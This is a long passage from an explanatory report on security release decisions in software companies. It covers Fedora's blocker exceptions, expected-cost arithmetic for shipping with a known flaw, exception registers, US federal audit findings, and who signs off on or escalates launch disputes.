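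Fedora can also accept a violation without delaying the release or granting an exception. In Fedora's *F40 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2024), the group considered a flaw in glibc, a basic library that most Linux programs use, which might have let an attacker run code remotely. The library's maintainer thought an attack was unlikely during typical use of the installation media. The group therefore allowed the build to ship unchanged, provided an update was available on release day. For an online service, the equivalent might be to approve the build but keep the affected feature off until the fix arrives.

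A company could give the two decisions to different people, as it could with exceptions and risk acceptance. At Fedora, the same group made both within half an hour, and it already expected to let the installer bug through when it accepted the bug as a blocker. Separating the decisions therefore probably improved the record more than the decision itself.

### How a last-minute rule can reward late discovery

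Fedora's rule is more lenient towards late bugs, which gives people a reason to report them late. The five days run from when someone proposes the bug as a blocker, regardless of when anyone first noticed it. If a developer found a flaw in March but kept quiet until two days before the April meeting, the bug would be eligible for the exception, but it would not be if the developer had reported it promptly. Late bugs are also more likely to be eligible on the other ground, because there is less time to fix them.

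The groups can refuse an exception if someone should have proposed the bug earlier. Anyone can also report a Fedora bug, so a developer who keeps quiet about one can't be sure that others will too. In a company, the only people who know about a flaw may be the ones who want to launch. They don't have to hide anything, since they could schedule the penetration test for the final week so that flaws turn up late.

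A company that wants an exception for flaws found at the last minute should date each flaw from the day anyone first knew of it, and ask for a written explanation of why nobody found it sooner. It could also exclude the most severe flaws from the exception.

Ben Cotton, a program manager for Fedora at Red Hat, described another problem that had come up at a go/no-go meeting. The group might excuse a bug because there was no time to fix it, then delay the release for some other reason. The bug would still be excused, even though there was now another week to fix it. He proposed that a last-minute exception lapse if the release is a no-go. Fedora's current rule doesn't include this, although the groups can vote again on a bug if they have a reason to.

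### Signs of a weak review

Several signs suggest that a final review has little influence on whether a product ships:

- The review starts after the company has announced the launch date. Fedora announces dates too, but it treats them as targets and can move them by a week at a time. A company that has booked a conference hall has much less freedom.
- There is no time for fixes between the review and the launch. If the reviewer reports on Thursday and the product ships on Friday, almost any serious finding will have to become an exception.
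- Most requests for exceptions arrive in the final week, although the team knew months earlier which requirements it would miss.
- The gate has never held a launch. This can be innocent, because teams may fix everything early if they expect a strict review. To tell the difference, look at what happened to the blockers that reviewers found. If engineers fixed most of them before release, the gate is probably working, but if nearly all of them became exceptions, it probably isn't.
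- The group approves a release with people or tests missing. Nobody from release engineering was officially present when Fedora approved version 44, because of holidays and time zones, so two other participants stood in and said it was fine. In April 2024, nobody at the Fedora 40 meeting had the hardware to test installation alongside macOS, and the group relied on a test that had passed in February.

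## Weighing a delay against shipping a known flaw

With a bug bar, a company can decide most findings without estimating a probability. But teams still ask for exceptions, and a company without a bar has to judge each finding individually. In either case, the decision-maker has to weigh the harm from delaying the launch against the harm an attacker might do before the fix is ready.

### The calculation

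The comparison needs four numbers. Let h be the chance that someone exploits the flaw in any given week, w the number of weeks until the fix, L the loss if someone exploits it, and D the cost of each week of delay. The chance of getting through one week without an attack is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h)^w. The company should therefore hold the launch if

(1 − (1 − h)^w) × L > w × D

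In an invented example, the document-sharing service has a 0.5% chance of being attacked each week, and the fix takes 6 weeks. An attack would cost $40 million, and each week of delay costs $150,000. The chance of an attack before the fix is then 2.96%, so shipping now has an expected cost of about $1.19 million. Waiting costs $0.9 million, so the company should block the launch.

Now suppose that for $100,000 the company can add a compensating control that cuts the weekly chance of an attack to 0.2%. The expected loss falls to about $0.48 million, and the total cost of shipping to about $0.58 million. The company should ship once the control is in place.

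Without the control, the two options cost the same when h is about 0.38% a week, which is a 1 in 44 chance of an attack over the six weeks. It's easier to argue about whether h is above or below 0.38% than to estimate it from nothing.

The length of the fix has little effect on the decision when h is small. The chance of an attack is then roughly w × h, so w appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels out. The choice depends mainly on whether h × L, here $200,000 a week, exceeds D, here $150,000. Waiting would still be cheaper with a sixteen-week fix, and shipping would become cheaper only if the fix took more than two years.

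This assumes the fix takes equally long whether or not the product ships, which probably isn't true. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) points out that after a product ships, engineers also have to adapt the fix to every supported version, schedule its release and get customers to upgrade. He argues that a deferred flaw rejoins the queue behind newer work and people rarely reconsider it. If the team ships and then takes twelve weeks instead of six, the expected cost rises to about $2.3 million. Even with the control, shipping beats waiting only if the fix arrives within about ten weeks.

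Deadlines seem to affect how long fixes take. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports researchers' discoveries to software makers, gives them 120 days to release a fix. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and vulnerability research, the median time to a fix in a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median for outside reports in 2026 was 36 to 45 days. Blocking a launch also puts the team under a deadline to fix the flaw, and shipping removes that deadline.

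The comparison should cover all of a product's open flaws together, because a single delay can fix several. Three unrelated flaws, each with a weekly chance of 0.2%, would have an expected cost of $0.48 million each, so a reviewer who took them one at a time would ship all three. Their combined expected cost is about $1.42 million, so the company should wait if engineers can fix all three in the same six weeks.

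Adding up the risks of flaws that aren't independent exaggerates the total, though. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) gives the example of fifteen flaws in the same web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. If the flaws are independent, the chance that someone exploits at least one is about 26%, but if effectively either all of them are exploited or none are, it is about 2%.

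### When other people bear the loss

The $40 million includes everyone's losses. If customers bear three quarters of it, the company's expected cost of shipping is only about $0.3 million, while waiting costs it $0.9 million, so it ships. The total expected harm is still $1.19 million, but about $0.89 million of that falls on customers, who had no say in the decision. A company that counts only its own losses would wait only if h were above about 1.6% a week, four times the break-even value when everyone's losses are counted.

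Customers can't correct this by paying less for risky software because, as Sistany notes, they don't know the flaw exists. Reporting rules don't help much either. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to give an early warning within 24 hours, but only once someone is actively exploiting a flaw. A company that finds a flaw, rates it and ships anyway doesn't have to report it until then.

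Customers' losses can be very large. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 38,000 paid cyber insurance claims in the United States, with a median of $83,000. For incidents in which critical software contained malicious code or a crippling bug, the median was $252,666, and the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million. Even these figures reflect policy limits rather than the full losses.

A company that counts its customers' losses from an attack should also count what customers lose by waiting. If the service would save them $100,000 a week, a six-week delay costs $1.5 million in all, and shipping becomes the better choice for everyone taken together, though it may still be a bad choice for the customer whose documents get stolen.

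Economists who study early releases don't simply conclude that companies ship too soon. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on patching it. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a larger market gives the firm more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later. Yet in the model, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The 2006 version of the paper retains this result. With a competitor in the model, the firm with the more valuable product releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patching.

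Bearing more of the cost of defects doesn't necessarily make a company delay its release, either. A company that hosts its own software, like the document-sharing service, bears more of that cost than one whose customers run the software themselves. But in the *Patching the Cloud* model, the hosting company does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them.

Both models deal with defects in general. An ordinary bug inconveniences whoever runs into it, but attackers search for security flaws and can use one against every customer at once. The models are good evidence that releasing early can be rational and even useful, but weak evidence about whether to ship a flaw that exposes people's files.

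### Releasing to a few users first

Product teams often propose releasing to 10% of users now and to the rest after the fix. If the expected loss and the cost of delay both scale with the share of users affected, the company takes on a tenth of the expected loss, about $0.12 million, and nine-tenths of the cost of delay, $0.81 million. The total is $0.93 million, slightly worse than waiting. Under that assumption, the cost of a partial release always falls between the costs of a full launch and a full delay, so it can never beat the cheaper of the two.

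A delay can help if it reduces the risk by more than it reduces the number of users, but it can do great damage if it reduces the risk by less.

| Option | Expected loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fix | $0 | $0.90m | $0.90m |
| 10% of users, everything in proportion | $0.12m | $0.81m | $0.93m |
| 10% of users, chance of attack also halves | $0.06m | $0.81m | $0.87m |
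| 10% of users, chance of attack also falls to a tenth | $0.01m | $0.81m | $0.82m |
| 10% of users, but an attack costs the full $40m | $1.19m | $0.81m | $2.00m |

The fourth row may be realistic for the document-sharing flaw. An attacker needs an account, so admitting only a tenth of the customers removes nine tenths of both the possible attackers and the possible victims. If the company chooses customers it knows, the chance of an attack probably falls further. The last row applies if the new service connects to older systems that hold everyone's data, because one attacker among the first users could then reach all of it.

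A limited release can also make an attack less likely by giving defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that, in a model concerning AI systems that can find software flaws, early access for defenders cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. A company can also limit the loss from an attack, for example by refusing uploads of medical or financial records until the flaw is fixed.

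The remaining benefit of shipping now is information. Like Microsoft, Google normally releases changes in stages, and Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers who see anything unexpected to reverse the change before looking for the cause. Reversing a change can end a crash, but it can't recover stolen documents or an AI model that strangers have downloaded. The first users may still provide useful information about demand. If hardly anyone wants the service, each week of delay costs less than $150,000, and the case for waiting gets stronger.

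### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody at the company knows h, and a flaw that the company found before launch has no score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which covers only publicly listed vulnerabilities. For those, EPSS gives the chance that attackers will exploit each one within the next 30 days. A score of 2% works out at about 0.47% a week. Mell and Spring (2025) also warn in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that EPSS scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

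The company could also start from the average exploitation rate. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), 0.6% of published vulnerabilities for Chinese firms had detected exploitation within 90 days, about half the rate for large firms elsewhere. The rate for those large firms, about 1.2% over 90 days, is about 0.09% a week. At that rate, shipping the document-sharing service would have an expected cost of about $0.23 million, and the company should go ahead.

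The average is a poor guide to this flaw. Changing digits in a web address takes no skill, and a detection rate leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. But outsiders haven't heard of the flaw, and attacks tend to increase after disclosure. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% are both reasonable, and the break-even point lies between them.

The value of h is also unlikely to stay constant. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, and found that the risk falls with time since publication. At the steep end of their recommended range, the daily risk after 90 days is about a tenth of the risk on the first day. For a flaw that is still secret, h might be close to zero until a curious customer finds it, and then very high.

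Researchers also disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, by one measure, the mean time to a public exploit fell from 2.3 years for vulnerabilities published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop must come from the method, since a vulnerability published in 2026 can't yet have taken two years to exploit. *SoK* avoids much of this problem by counting only vulnerabilities that entered the government catalogue within 90 days, and finds a median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Neither result is enough to calculate h, because h also depends on how many flaws attackers use at all.

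The loss is no easier to estimate. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) put the median reported loss from security incidents between 2015 and 2024 at $603,000, but the mean at $14 million, because a few very large losses pull it up. Suppose the $40 million in the example is the average of a 90% chance of losing $5 million and a 10% chance of losing $355 million. Someone who considers only the typical attack will enter $5 million, and shipping will appear to cost about $0.15 million instead of $1.19 million.

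Losses may not even have a stable average. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from more than 150 events that each hit several organisations, using the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss. They found that an event ten times larger is only about 5.5 times rarer. If that pattern continues, each tenfold increase in size adds almost twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total depends on the largest event size included in the estimate.

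*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites two earlier studies of cyber losses in which the fitted model also has an infinite average. Real losses are finite, and Henderson and colleagues couldn't rule out curves with thinner tails. But a company should at least work out the example with a much larger L before relying on it. It should also ask whether it could survive the loss, because a 3% chance of bankruptcy is worse for most companies than a certain bill for the same expected amount.

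The evidence on expert judgement is discouraging. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS to rate the severity of flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated flaws again, and 68% of those 59 changed at least one severity rating. Rating severity on a form with fixed questions should be easier than estimating a weekly probability.

Many practitioners seldom think in probabilities. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) found that likelihood and size of impact played no discernible part in how they described risks. Instead, they described how a system was set up, what was wrong with it and how someone could attack it. Estimating probabilities remains difficult even with careful preparation. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked eleven specialists how likely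 a criminal group was to succeed with malware with an AI model's help, and had to discard the answers of two who had misread the question.

These are honest errors. The people who know the product best usually also want to ship it. Lowering their estimate of h from 0.5% to 0.37% is enough to reverse the answer in the example, and no evidence could show that 0.37% was wrong. They also supply D, and can overstate it just as easily. The control's effect is also easy to overestimate. Shaffer and Voicu note that a control that catches 70% of attacks will look almost perfect in its own logs, which contain only the attacks it detected. The control in the example has some room for error, since it needs to lower h only to about 0.34% for shipping to beat a six-week delay.

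A company can reduce the bias by having someone with no stake in the launch date estimate h and L, and by asking the finance department for D. If different reasonable estimates lead to different answers, the calculation is inconclusive, and the company should use whatever rule it set beforehand.

### Error budgets and why security lacks one

Google has such a rule for reliability. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, so if the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. As long as the service stays within the budget, the team releases new versions as usual. Once the service exceeds the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems, until the service is back within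 its target.

The developers and the reliability engineers agree on the target before they know whose launch it will stop, then measure results against it, so nobody has to predict whether a particular release will cause trouble. Google credits this with removing much of the tension between the two groups.

The rule still leaves some room for judgement. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, consider a service with the same target, where half of all requests fail for an hour. The failures use about 70% of the 30-day error budget, and background errors use up the rest. The policy they describe lets releases continue if engineers have found the cause and think it unlikely to recur, whereas Thurgood's version would stop releases.

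Security has no equivalent, partly because a failed request shows up in the logs at once, while a theft may not. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average. A company that shipped the document-sharing flaw and fixed it six weeks later might see nothing unusual and still not know whether anyone had exploited it.

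Attacks are also too rare for a company to judge its decisions by counting them. In the example, shipping is the wrong decision, but 97% of the time no attack happens before the fix. Even if the company left the flaw open for a whole year, there would be a 77% chance of no attack, so a manager who always ships could build up an excellent record. Failed requests in an online game all do about the same harm, but a breach might expose one file or all of them. A company would also find it hard to tell its customers that it had budgeted for a certain number of breaches a year.

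Sistany proposes measuring the share of confirmed vulnerabilities a team fixes before each release. The unfixed ones are likely to include the hardest to repair, such as a permission check in the wrong part of the system, and these are often valuable to attackers. A team can also raise this share by searching less thoroughly, so Sistany wants companies to state what they scanned and how.

A company can also limit how many days a flaw may stay unfixed, depending on its risk. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while deferring low-risk ones. Sistany explains that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous and can leave the least dangerous until the next major upgrade. The deadline can run from the moment an agency's own scan finds the flaw. Agencies can't easily meet the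 deadlines by scanning less, because their systems report vulnerabilities to CISA automatically. A software company could copy this by sending scan results straight to the people who run the gate, before the product team can edit them.

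## Recording exceptions and keeping the register

Launching the document-sharing service was cheaper than waiting, but only if the compensating control worked and the fix arrived within about ten weeks. A few months later, the people who did the calculation may have forgotten both conditions or changed jobs. The company should therefore write the conditions into an exception record and have someone check later whether they still hold.

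### What the record should contain

Published lists of fields for an exception record tend to be short. Microsoft tells companies to document the reason for the exception, any short-term actions that reduce the risk, a repair plan and an expiry date. The University of California, Santa Barbara asks for the need, the affected system, alternative controls, the sensitivity of the data, the duration and a long-term plan. Neither list includes a risk owner.

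A fuller record for the document-sharing service might look like this, with an invented launch date of 11 January 2027.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Bug bar: no release with a known Important flaw | People using one exception to excuse other flaws |
| Scope | Sharing feature, version 1.0, at most 200 invited customers | The team opening the service to everyone under the same approval |
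| Reason | Moving the permission check takes six weeks, and each week of delay costs $150,000 | Renewal out of habit after the reason has gone |
| Risk | Any customer can open another's files by changing digits in a web address. 1.2% chance of an attack in six weeks; $40 million loss, of which customers bear three quarters | An approver signing without understanding the harm |
| Compensating control | Invitation only. An alert when one account tries more than 20 file addresses in a minute; the engineer on call then switches sharing off. Last test: 8 January | Reliance on a control that nobody has tried |
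| Risk owner | Ruth Abbott, head of the documents business | A loss that nobody answers for |
| Approver | Colin Marsh, vice-president, 8 January | Approval by someone without the authority |
| Repair plan | New check in testing by 8 February and live by 22 February; two named engineers | A promise to fix the flaw "later" |
| Expiry date | 22 February. Sharing switches off that day unless someone approves an extension | A temporary exception becoming permanent |
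| Reopen if | An outsider reports the flaw, the control fails a test, the repair date slips, or the team wants more than 200 customers | Reliance on a decision after the facts have changed |

The description of the risk deserves the most care, because a busy approver may read little else. A manager is more likely to object to "one customer can read another's files" than to "authorisation weakness in sharing module", even if both accurately describe the same flaw. The description should also cover what other people could lose. Under the Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization (SPA&A) Handbook*, which risks a waiver may cover depends partly on trade-offs between the department's own interests and the possible effects on individuals, other organisations and the country.

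The record needs to list events that would reopen the decision, as well as an expiry date. The expiry date ensures a review if the repair is late. But if a researcher publishes the flaw on 14 January, the estimated 0.2% weekly chance of attack is immediately out of date, and the company should reconsider then rather than wait until 22 February. Any extension past 22 March also needs a new calculation, because the ten weeks will be over by then.

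### From request to closure

Under Microsoft's current guidance, a team asks for an exception when it can't comply with a security policy in the time allowed. The severity of the risk determines which level of management reviews the request. Managers formally approve or deny it, and each approved exception is tracked until the team fixes the problem or the exception expires. If the risk changes, managers review the exception again. If the exception expires before the team fixes the problem, the approval process starts over.

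Because the severity rating determines how senior the approver must be, a team has a second reason to argue for a lower rating. Even if the flaw stays over the bug bar, the exception request may no longer need a senior manager's approval.

GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* covers exceptions to the company's general policies but does not yet cover its draft launch reviews. An employee files a request, which either the head of their department or the people who maintain the policy must approve first. A compliance group then checks whether the exception would affect the company's regulatory obligations. The team that owns the policy checks that the request includes suitable compensating controls, judges the overall risk and records a decision. GitLab enters the exception in a central log and reviews it as the expiry date approaches. Any extension needs a new request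 and approval.

One weakness is that the department head may approve the request before the policy owner has judged the risk. A company that copies this process should have the department head confirm the approval once the assessment is complete.

Both companies limit exceptions in time, but neither describes what happens to a live product when an exception expires without a new approval. The gate can't hold back the document-sharing service on 22 February, because customers are already using it. In the invented record, the feature therefore switches off by default, so the people who want to keep it running have to make the case, rather than those who want it fixed.

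### What the US framework asks for

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of recommended practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218* reproduces version 1.1, which NIST published in 2022. The framework's examples include recording approvals, rejections and exception requests, along with the reason for each approved exception. They also include keeping these records for auditors throughout the software's life and periodically re-evaluating all approved exceptions.

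NIST's draft *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) still lists periodic reviews among its examples, but NIST says none of the examples are mandatory. The draft also sets no interval for reviewing exceptions, so a company could go years between reviews and still say it follows the framework. Quarterly reviews are probably enough if each exception also has an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it.

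Reviewing all approved exceptions is more useful than reviewing only those about to expire, because it shows a company how much risk it has accepted in total. Recording rejections is also useful, since a register that contains only approvals can't show whether anyone ever refuses a request.

*Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM)* (Williams, Migues and colleagues, 2025) combines ten standards and frameworks with the practices of nine firms. One of its tasks, G.5.2 *Track security risks and decisions*, is to record exceptions and re-evaluate them periodically, possibly with a review board. A board that sees requests from every product is more likely to notice when several of them depend on the same thing.

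### Adding up the accepted risks

An approver normally sees one request at a time, so a company can take on a combined risk that nobody has accepted. Suppose it has 30 open exceptions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a breach over the next year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, though each manager may have accepted a risk of only 1%.

A company that wants to keep the total below 10% can have only ten such exceptions open all year. An eleventh would take it to 10.5%, although it is no riskier than the first. The reviewer could refuse it, or ask which of the other ten the company will close to make room.

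How long exceptions stay open matters as much as how many there are. If each of the thirty exceptions closed after six weeks, the chance of a breach that year would be only about 3.4%.

The chance of at least one breach is lower if the exceptions share a cause, as several flaws in one web framework do. It falls to 1% if the only danger is that an attacker breaks into a login system that every product uses, but that attack would hit all thirty products at once. The expected number of breaches is 0.3 a year in both cases, but the shared cause replaces a fairly likely small loss with an unlikely one that the company might not survive.

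A shared control can also make all the estimates wrong at once, even if each record was reasonable when its approver signed it. Suppose there are 30 exceptions, each with an estimated 1% chance of a breach this year, and every estimate assumes that the same alert system works. If that system is broken all year and each risk rises to 10%, the chance of at least one breach is 96%, and the company should expect about three.

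To find such connections, someone should sort the register by control, by system and by rule:

- If thirty exceptions rely on one alert system, that system needs much more testing than any single exception would justify.
- Two exceptions on the same system may be worse together, like the flaws that Chromium rates as a chain.
- Many exceptions to the same rule may mean that the rule is impractical, or only that the company has just tightened it.

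This requires a central register. NASA's inspector general found that the agency didn't centrally track its efforts to reduce supply-chain security risks, which was one of the gaps that kept it from managing risk as a whole (NASA OIG, 2025).

### Late repairs, missing owners and untested controls

Companies rarely publish their exception registers, so the best figures come from audits of US government agencies. These audits cover systems already in use and examine repair plans for known weaknesses rather than launch exceptions. But a repair plan, like an exception, needs an owner and a completion date, and it can become outdated in the same ways.

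The most predictable failure is renewing the same exception repeatedly. Suppose the repair to the document-sharing service is repeatedly delayed, and the company renews the exception eight times for six weeks each. An estimate of a 1.2% chance of an attack before the next expiry date could be correct in every request. But over all 54 weeks, including the original six, the chance is about 10% and the expected loss is about $4.1 million, compared with $0.48 million for a single six-week period.

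GitLab requires a new request for each extension, which makes someone reconsider the decision. But this can also hide the flaw's age, because a ninth extension looks like a new exception if every request gets a new number and start date. A company should link each extension to the original request and track the time since the first approval and the number of renewals.

Agencies sometimes let a repair date pass without renewing it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, followed up on 442 security findings at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). By July 2025, the department reported having fixed 379 (86%), including 27 of the 29 high-risk ones. The other two high-risk flaws had been open for 17 to 21 months, although the department's limit was 60 days. In March 2025, one high-risk flaw was 15 months past its repair date, and nobody had updated the date.

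The programme was going well in most respects, and the 86% figure reflects that. The age of the oldest serious finding is a better indication of whether deadlines are enforced.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the federal government, had similar trouble. Its inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found three systems with weaknesses in how they encrypted data sent between computers. OPM had plans to fix them, but the estimated completion dates had passed without an update, and one system's plan had been open since fiscal year 2022.

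Missing owners are easier to detect, because a company can compare the register with its staff directory every week and count the exceptions whose owner has left or changed jobs. If Ruth Abbott leaves the company in February, her name stays in the record, but she is no longer responsible for the exception. The risk of losing owners is especially high during reorganisations. VA officials told GAO that they had struggled to document repair plans because staff cuts had led the department to consolidate roles and reassign responsibilities.

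A compensating control can fail without anyone noticing. In the invented record, an alert goes off when one account tries more than 20 file addresses in a minute. A tester can easily set it off by trying a hundred in a minute, but should also try opening one file every ten minutes, because an attacker at that pace could read 144 a day without triggering the alert. If the slow attack works, the team should re-estimate the weekly chance of an attack, because launching was cheaper only while that chance stayed below about 0.34%.

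The test should also continue until the on-call engineer has switched sharing off, since an alert is no use if nobody reads it. GitLab's example of a control addresses this by combining audit logs with a review of what users did, but its policy owner only has to check that the requester has documented suitable controls. A better measure is the share of open exceptions whose control has passed a recent test by someone outside the product team.

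Independent testing takes staff that many organisations don't have. In VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), auditors found that people who supported a system often assessed its controls themselves. The VA's independent assessors could cover only a small portion of the systems due for authorisation each year. The department rejected the auditors' recommendations, arguing that federal guidance doesn't require an independent check of every control before authorisation. The auditors accepted that the department could choose which controls to check, but said they had seen no evidence that its independent assessors were focusing on the riskiest ones.

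A company with few testers could start with the controls that the most exceptions depend on.

### Risks that nobody recorded

None of these measures covers a risk that isn't in the register. First American, a US property-services company, had a flaw in its EaglePro application much like the one in the document-sharing example. According to Clifford Chance's *SEC Enforcement Action Against First American Underscores Importance of Accurate Disclosures* (2021), EaglePro contained 800 million document images, many showing social security numbers, bank account numbers or tax records. In May 2019 a journalist told the company that the flaw allowed unauthorised access.

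First American already knew about the flaw. Mondaq's *SEC Charges Company With Disclosure Controls Violation* explains that the company's rules classed it as medium risk and allowed 45 days to fix it. Someone mistakenly entered it in the tracking system as low risk, which extended the deadline to 90 days. The company missed that deadline, and nobody asked for a waiver.

First American had in effect accepted the risk, but no manager had decided to. An official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said senior management was "completely unaware" of the flaw, according to Hunton's *SEC Settles Charges Against Real Estate Services Company Over Control Failures*. The company paid a $487,616 penalty to settle a charge about its procedures for informing investors, so the amount doesn't measure what the flaw cost.

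An automatic daily list of findings that are past their deadline and have no valid exception would have exposed the problem. The list should be empty. At First American, the clerical error would have delayed the warning by 45 days but not prevented it. A company can catch such errors by comparing a sample of severity ratings in the tracking system with the original test reports.

Several audits have found known weaknesses that had not been recorded. More than a year after the VA learned of the 442 findings, seven high- or moderate-risk flaws had neither a fix nor a repair plan. The department had dealt with all seven by July 2025. VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2026) found several critical and high-severity flaws that staff had neither fixed on time nor covered with the required plans.

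The largest gap was at OPM. The agency's own monitoring found more than 740 security controls across 35 systems that were partly or wholly unmet, but the agency had only 208 open repair plans. Some plans may have covered several controls, so the difference doesn't prove that more than 500 weaknesses had no plan. But the auditors concluded that OPM hadn't consistently written plans for the risks it found. In the same audit, they gave OPM's central risk-tracking tool a score of 4 out of 5, so the agency evidently had a good place to record risks but didn't always use it.

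OPM agreed to document the missing risks, but added that it had changed its process in 2025 to track only significant findings, which saved paperwork and staff time. That is a reasonable aim, because readers could easily miss the twenty risks that matter in a register with 740 full records. But if minor findings are left out, nobody can tell from the register whether a missing risk was judged minor or forgotten. A single line with the reason, a name and a date would be enough to record that judgment, and one entry could cover a whole group of similar findings.

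## Who may sign, who may refuse and how disputes are escalated

The exception record for the document-sharing service names a risk owner and an approver, but it has no line for the security reviewer who found the flaw. That would be a serious omission in companies where a product can't ship until the security team approves it, but in others the security team only advises and a manager from the business signs.

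### A security veto or a business signature

Under Microsoft's 2012 procedure, the security advisor can veto a release by withholding a certificate, and only higher management can overrule the advisor. A product with the highest privacy rating also needs a privacy advisor's certificate, so either advisor can hold its release.

An advisor who reviews many products knows how attackers work and has no launch date to meet. The advisor's veto also gives product teams a reason to ask for advice months before launch, while the design is still easy to change, because they will need the advisor's certificate. Executives can ignore a security team that has no veto. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) recommends showing executives how attacks work, partly because they might otherwise choose faster release dates over security's recommendations.

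The BSIMM descriptions of sign-off assign the decision to the business, most explicitly for compliance risk. In SECURITM's copy of that description, the security group advises and the risk owner signs, even if there is no compliance risk to accept. Black Duck's BSIMM15 scorecard lists 58 of 121 firms as doing this.

The argument for a business signature is that the head of the documents business knows what a week's delay costs, controls the engineers who would fix the flaw, and has to explain any leak of customers' files. A security advisor gains little from a successful launch and may be blamed for a breach, so may refuse launches that would do more good than harm. Product teams may also stop worrying about a flaw once someone in security has signed for it.

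The advisor and the business head can each get the document-sharing decision wrong by counting only some of the costs. An advisor who considers only the risk of an attack would refuse even with the compensating control in place, when shipping costs less than waiting. A business head who counts only the company's quarter of the loss would accept a chance of attack about four times too high.

In practice, the two arrangements overlap. Microsoft's executives can overrule the advisor, and BSIMM's general sign-off activity requires the risk owner to use criteria that the security group has approved. The BSIMM15 counts imply that at least 20 of the 121 firms both enforce their checkpoints and require a sign-off. A company is probably best off requiring someone on the business side to sign for every accepted risk, and letting the security group hold the launch until someone senior to both has decided.

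### The federal authorising official

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, only one named person, the authorising official, can accept the risk of operating a US federal agency's system. This senior official typically controls the system's budget or runs the work it supports, much like a business risk owner. A representative can do all the preparation, but the official must make the decision and sign it personally. A contractor can't be an authorising official.

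The official can also refuse. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the system doesn't go into operation. If it is already running, all activity stops. The official can also withdraw an earlier authorisation if the people running the system break the conditions attached to it. Intermediate options include limiting the number of users or requiring more logging, much like the conditions on the document-sharing launch.

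Security and privacy officers help analyse the risk, but the official makes the decision after consulting whoever oversees risk across the agency, as required. If the official and the agency's senior privacy official can't agree on how to protect personal data, NIST refers them to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget.

A new authorising official can let an existing authorisation continue on new terms but can't extend its end date. The rule is useful for companies too. If Ruth Abbott left the documents business in February, her successor could take over the exception but would have to make a new decision to keep it open past 22 February.

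NIST also allows several officials to authorise a system jointly, and the authorisation lasts only while they all agree. A company could likewise make the head of the business and the head of security joint signatories, giving each a veto.

### How Microsoft and GitLab handle disputes

| | Microsoft (2012) | GitLab (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who escalates | The product team, after the advisor refuses | The business |
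| What the decision-makers read | One report, written by both sides | An opinion from the legal department |
| Who decides | Higher management | The chief executive and chief financial officer |
| What happens meanwhile | The product can't ship | The policy still applies |
| Time limit | None given | None given |

At Microsoft, the advisor and the team write a joint report describing the risk and the reason for the escalation. It normally goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the one responsible for security and privacy across the company. Writing the report together makes the two sides establish what they agree on before anyone senior gets involved, which probably settles some disputes. But the advisor may tone down an objection to get a text both sides can accept. Microsoft's procedure doesn't cover what happens if the two executives disagree.

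GitLab's escalation route, which covers exceptions to its general policies, brings in people from outside the dispute. The legal department drafts an opinion on the risks to the company of granting the exception, and the chief executive and chief financial officer make the final decision. The lawyers have no launch date to meet, but they may not know whether an alert would detect a slow attack, and their opinion on risks to the company could leave out most of what customers would lose. Sending every appeal to top executives should discourage trivial appeals, but it probably also discourages some good ones.

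A larger problem is that GitLab lets only the business appeal. If the policy's owner wrongly refuses an exception, the business can get the decision corrected, but a security engineer who thinks the owner wrongly granted one has no equivalent route.

### One dispute under both arrangements

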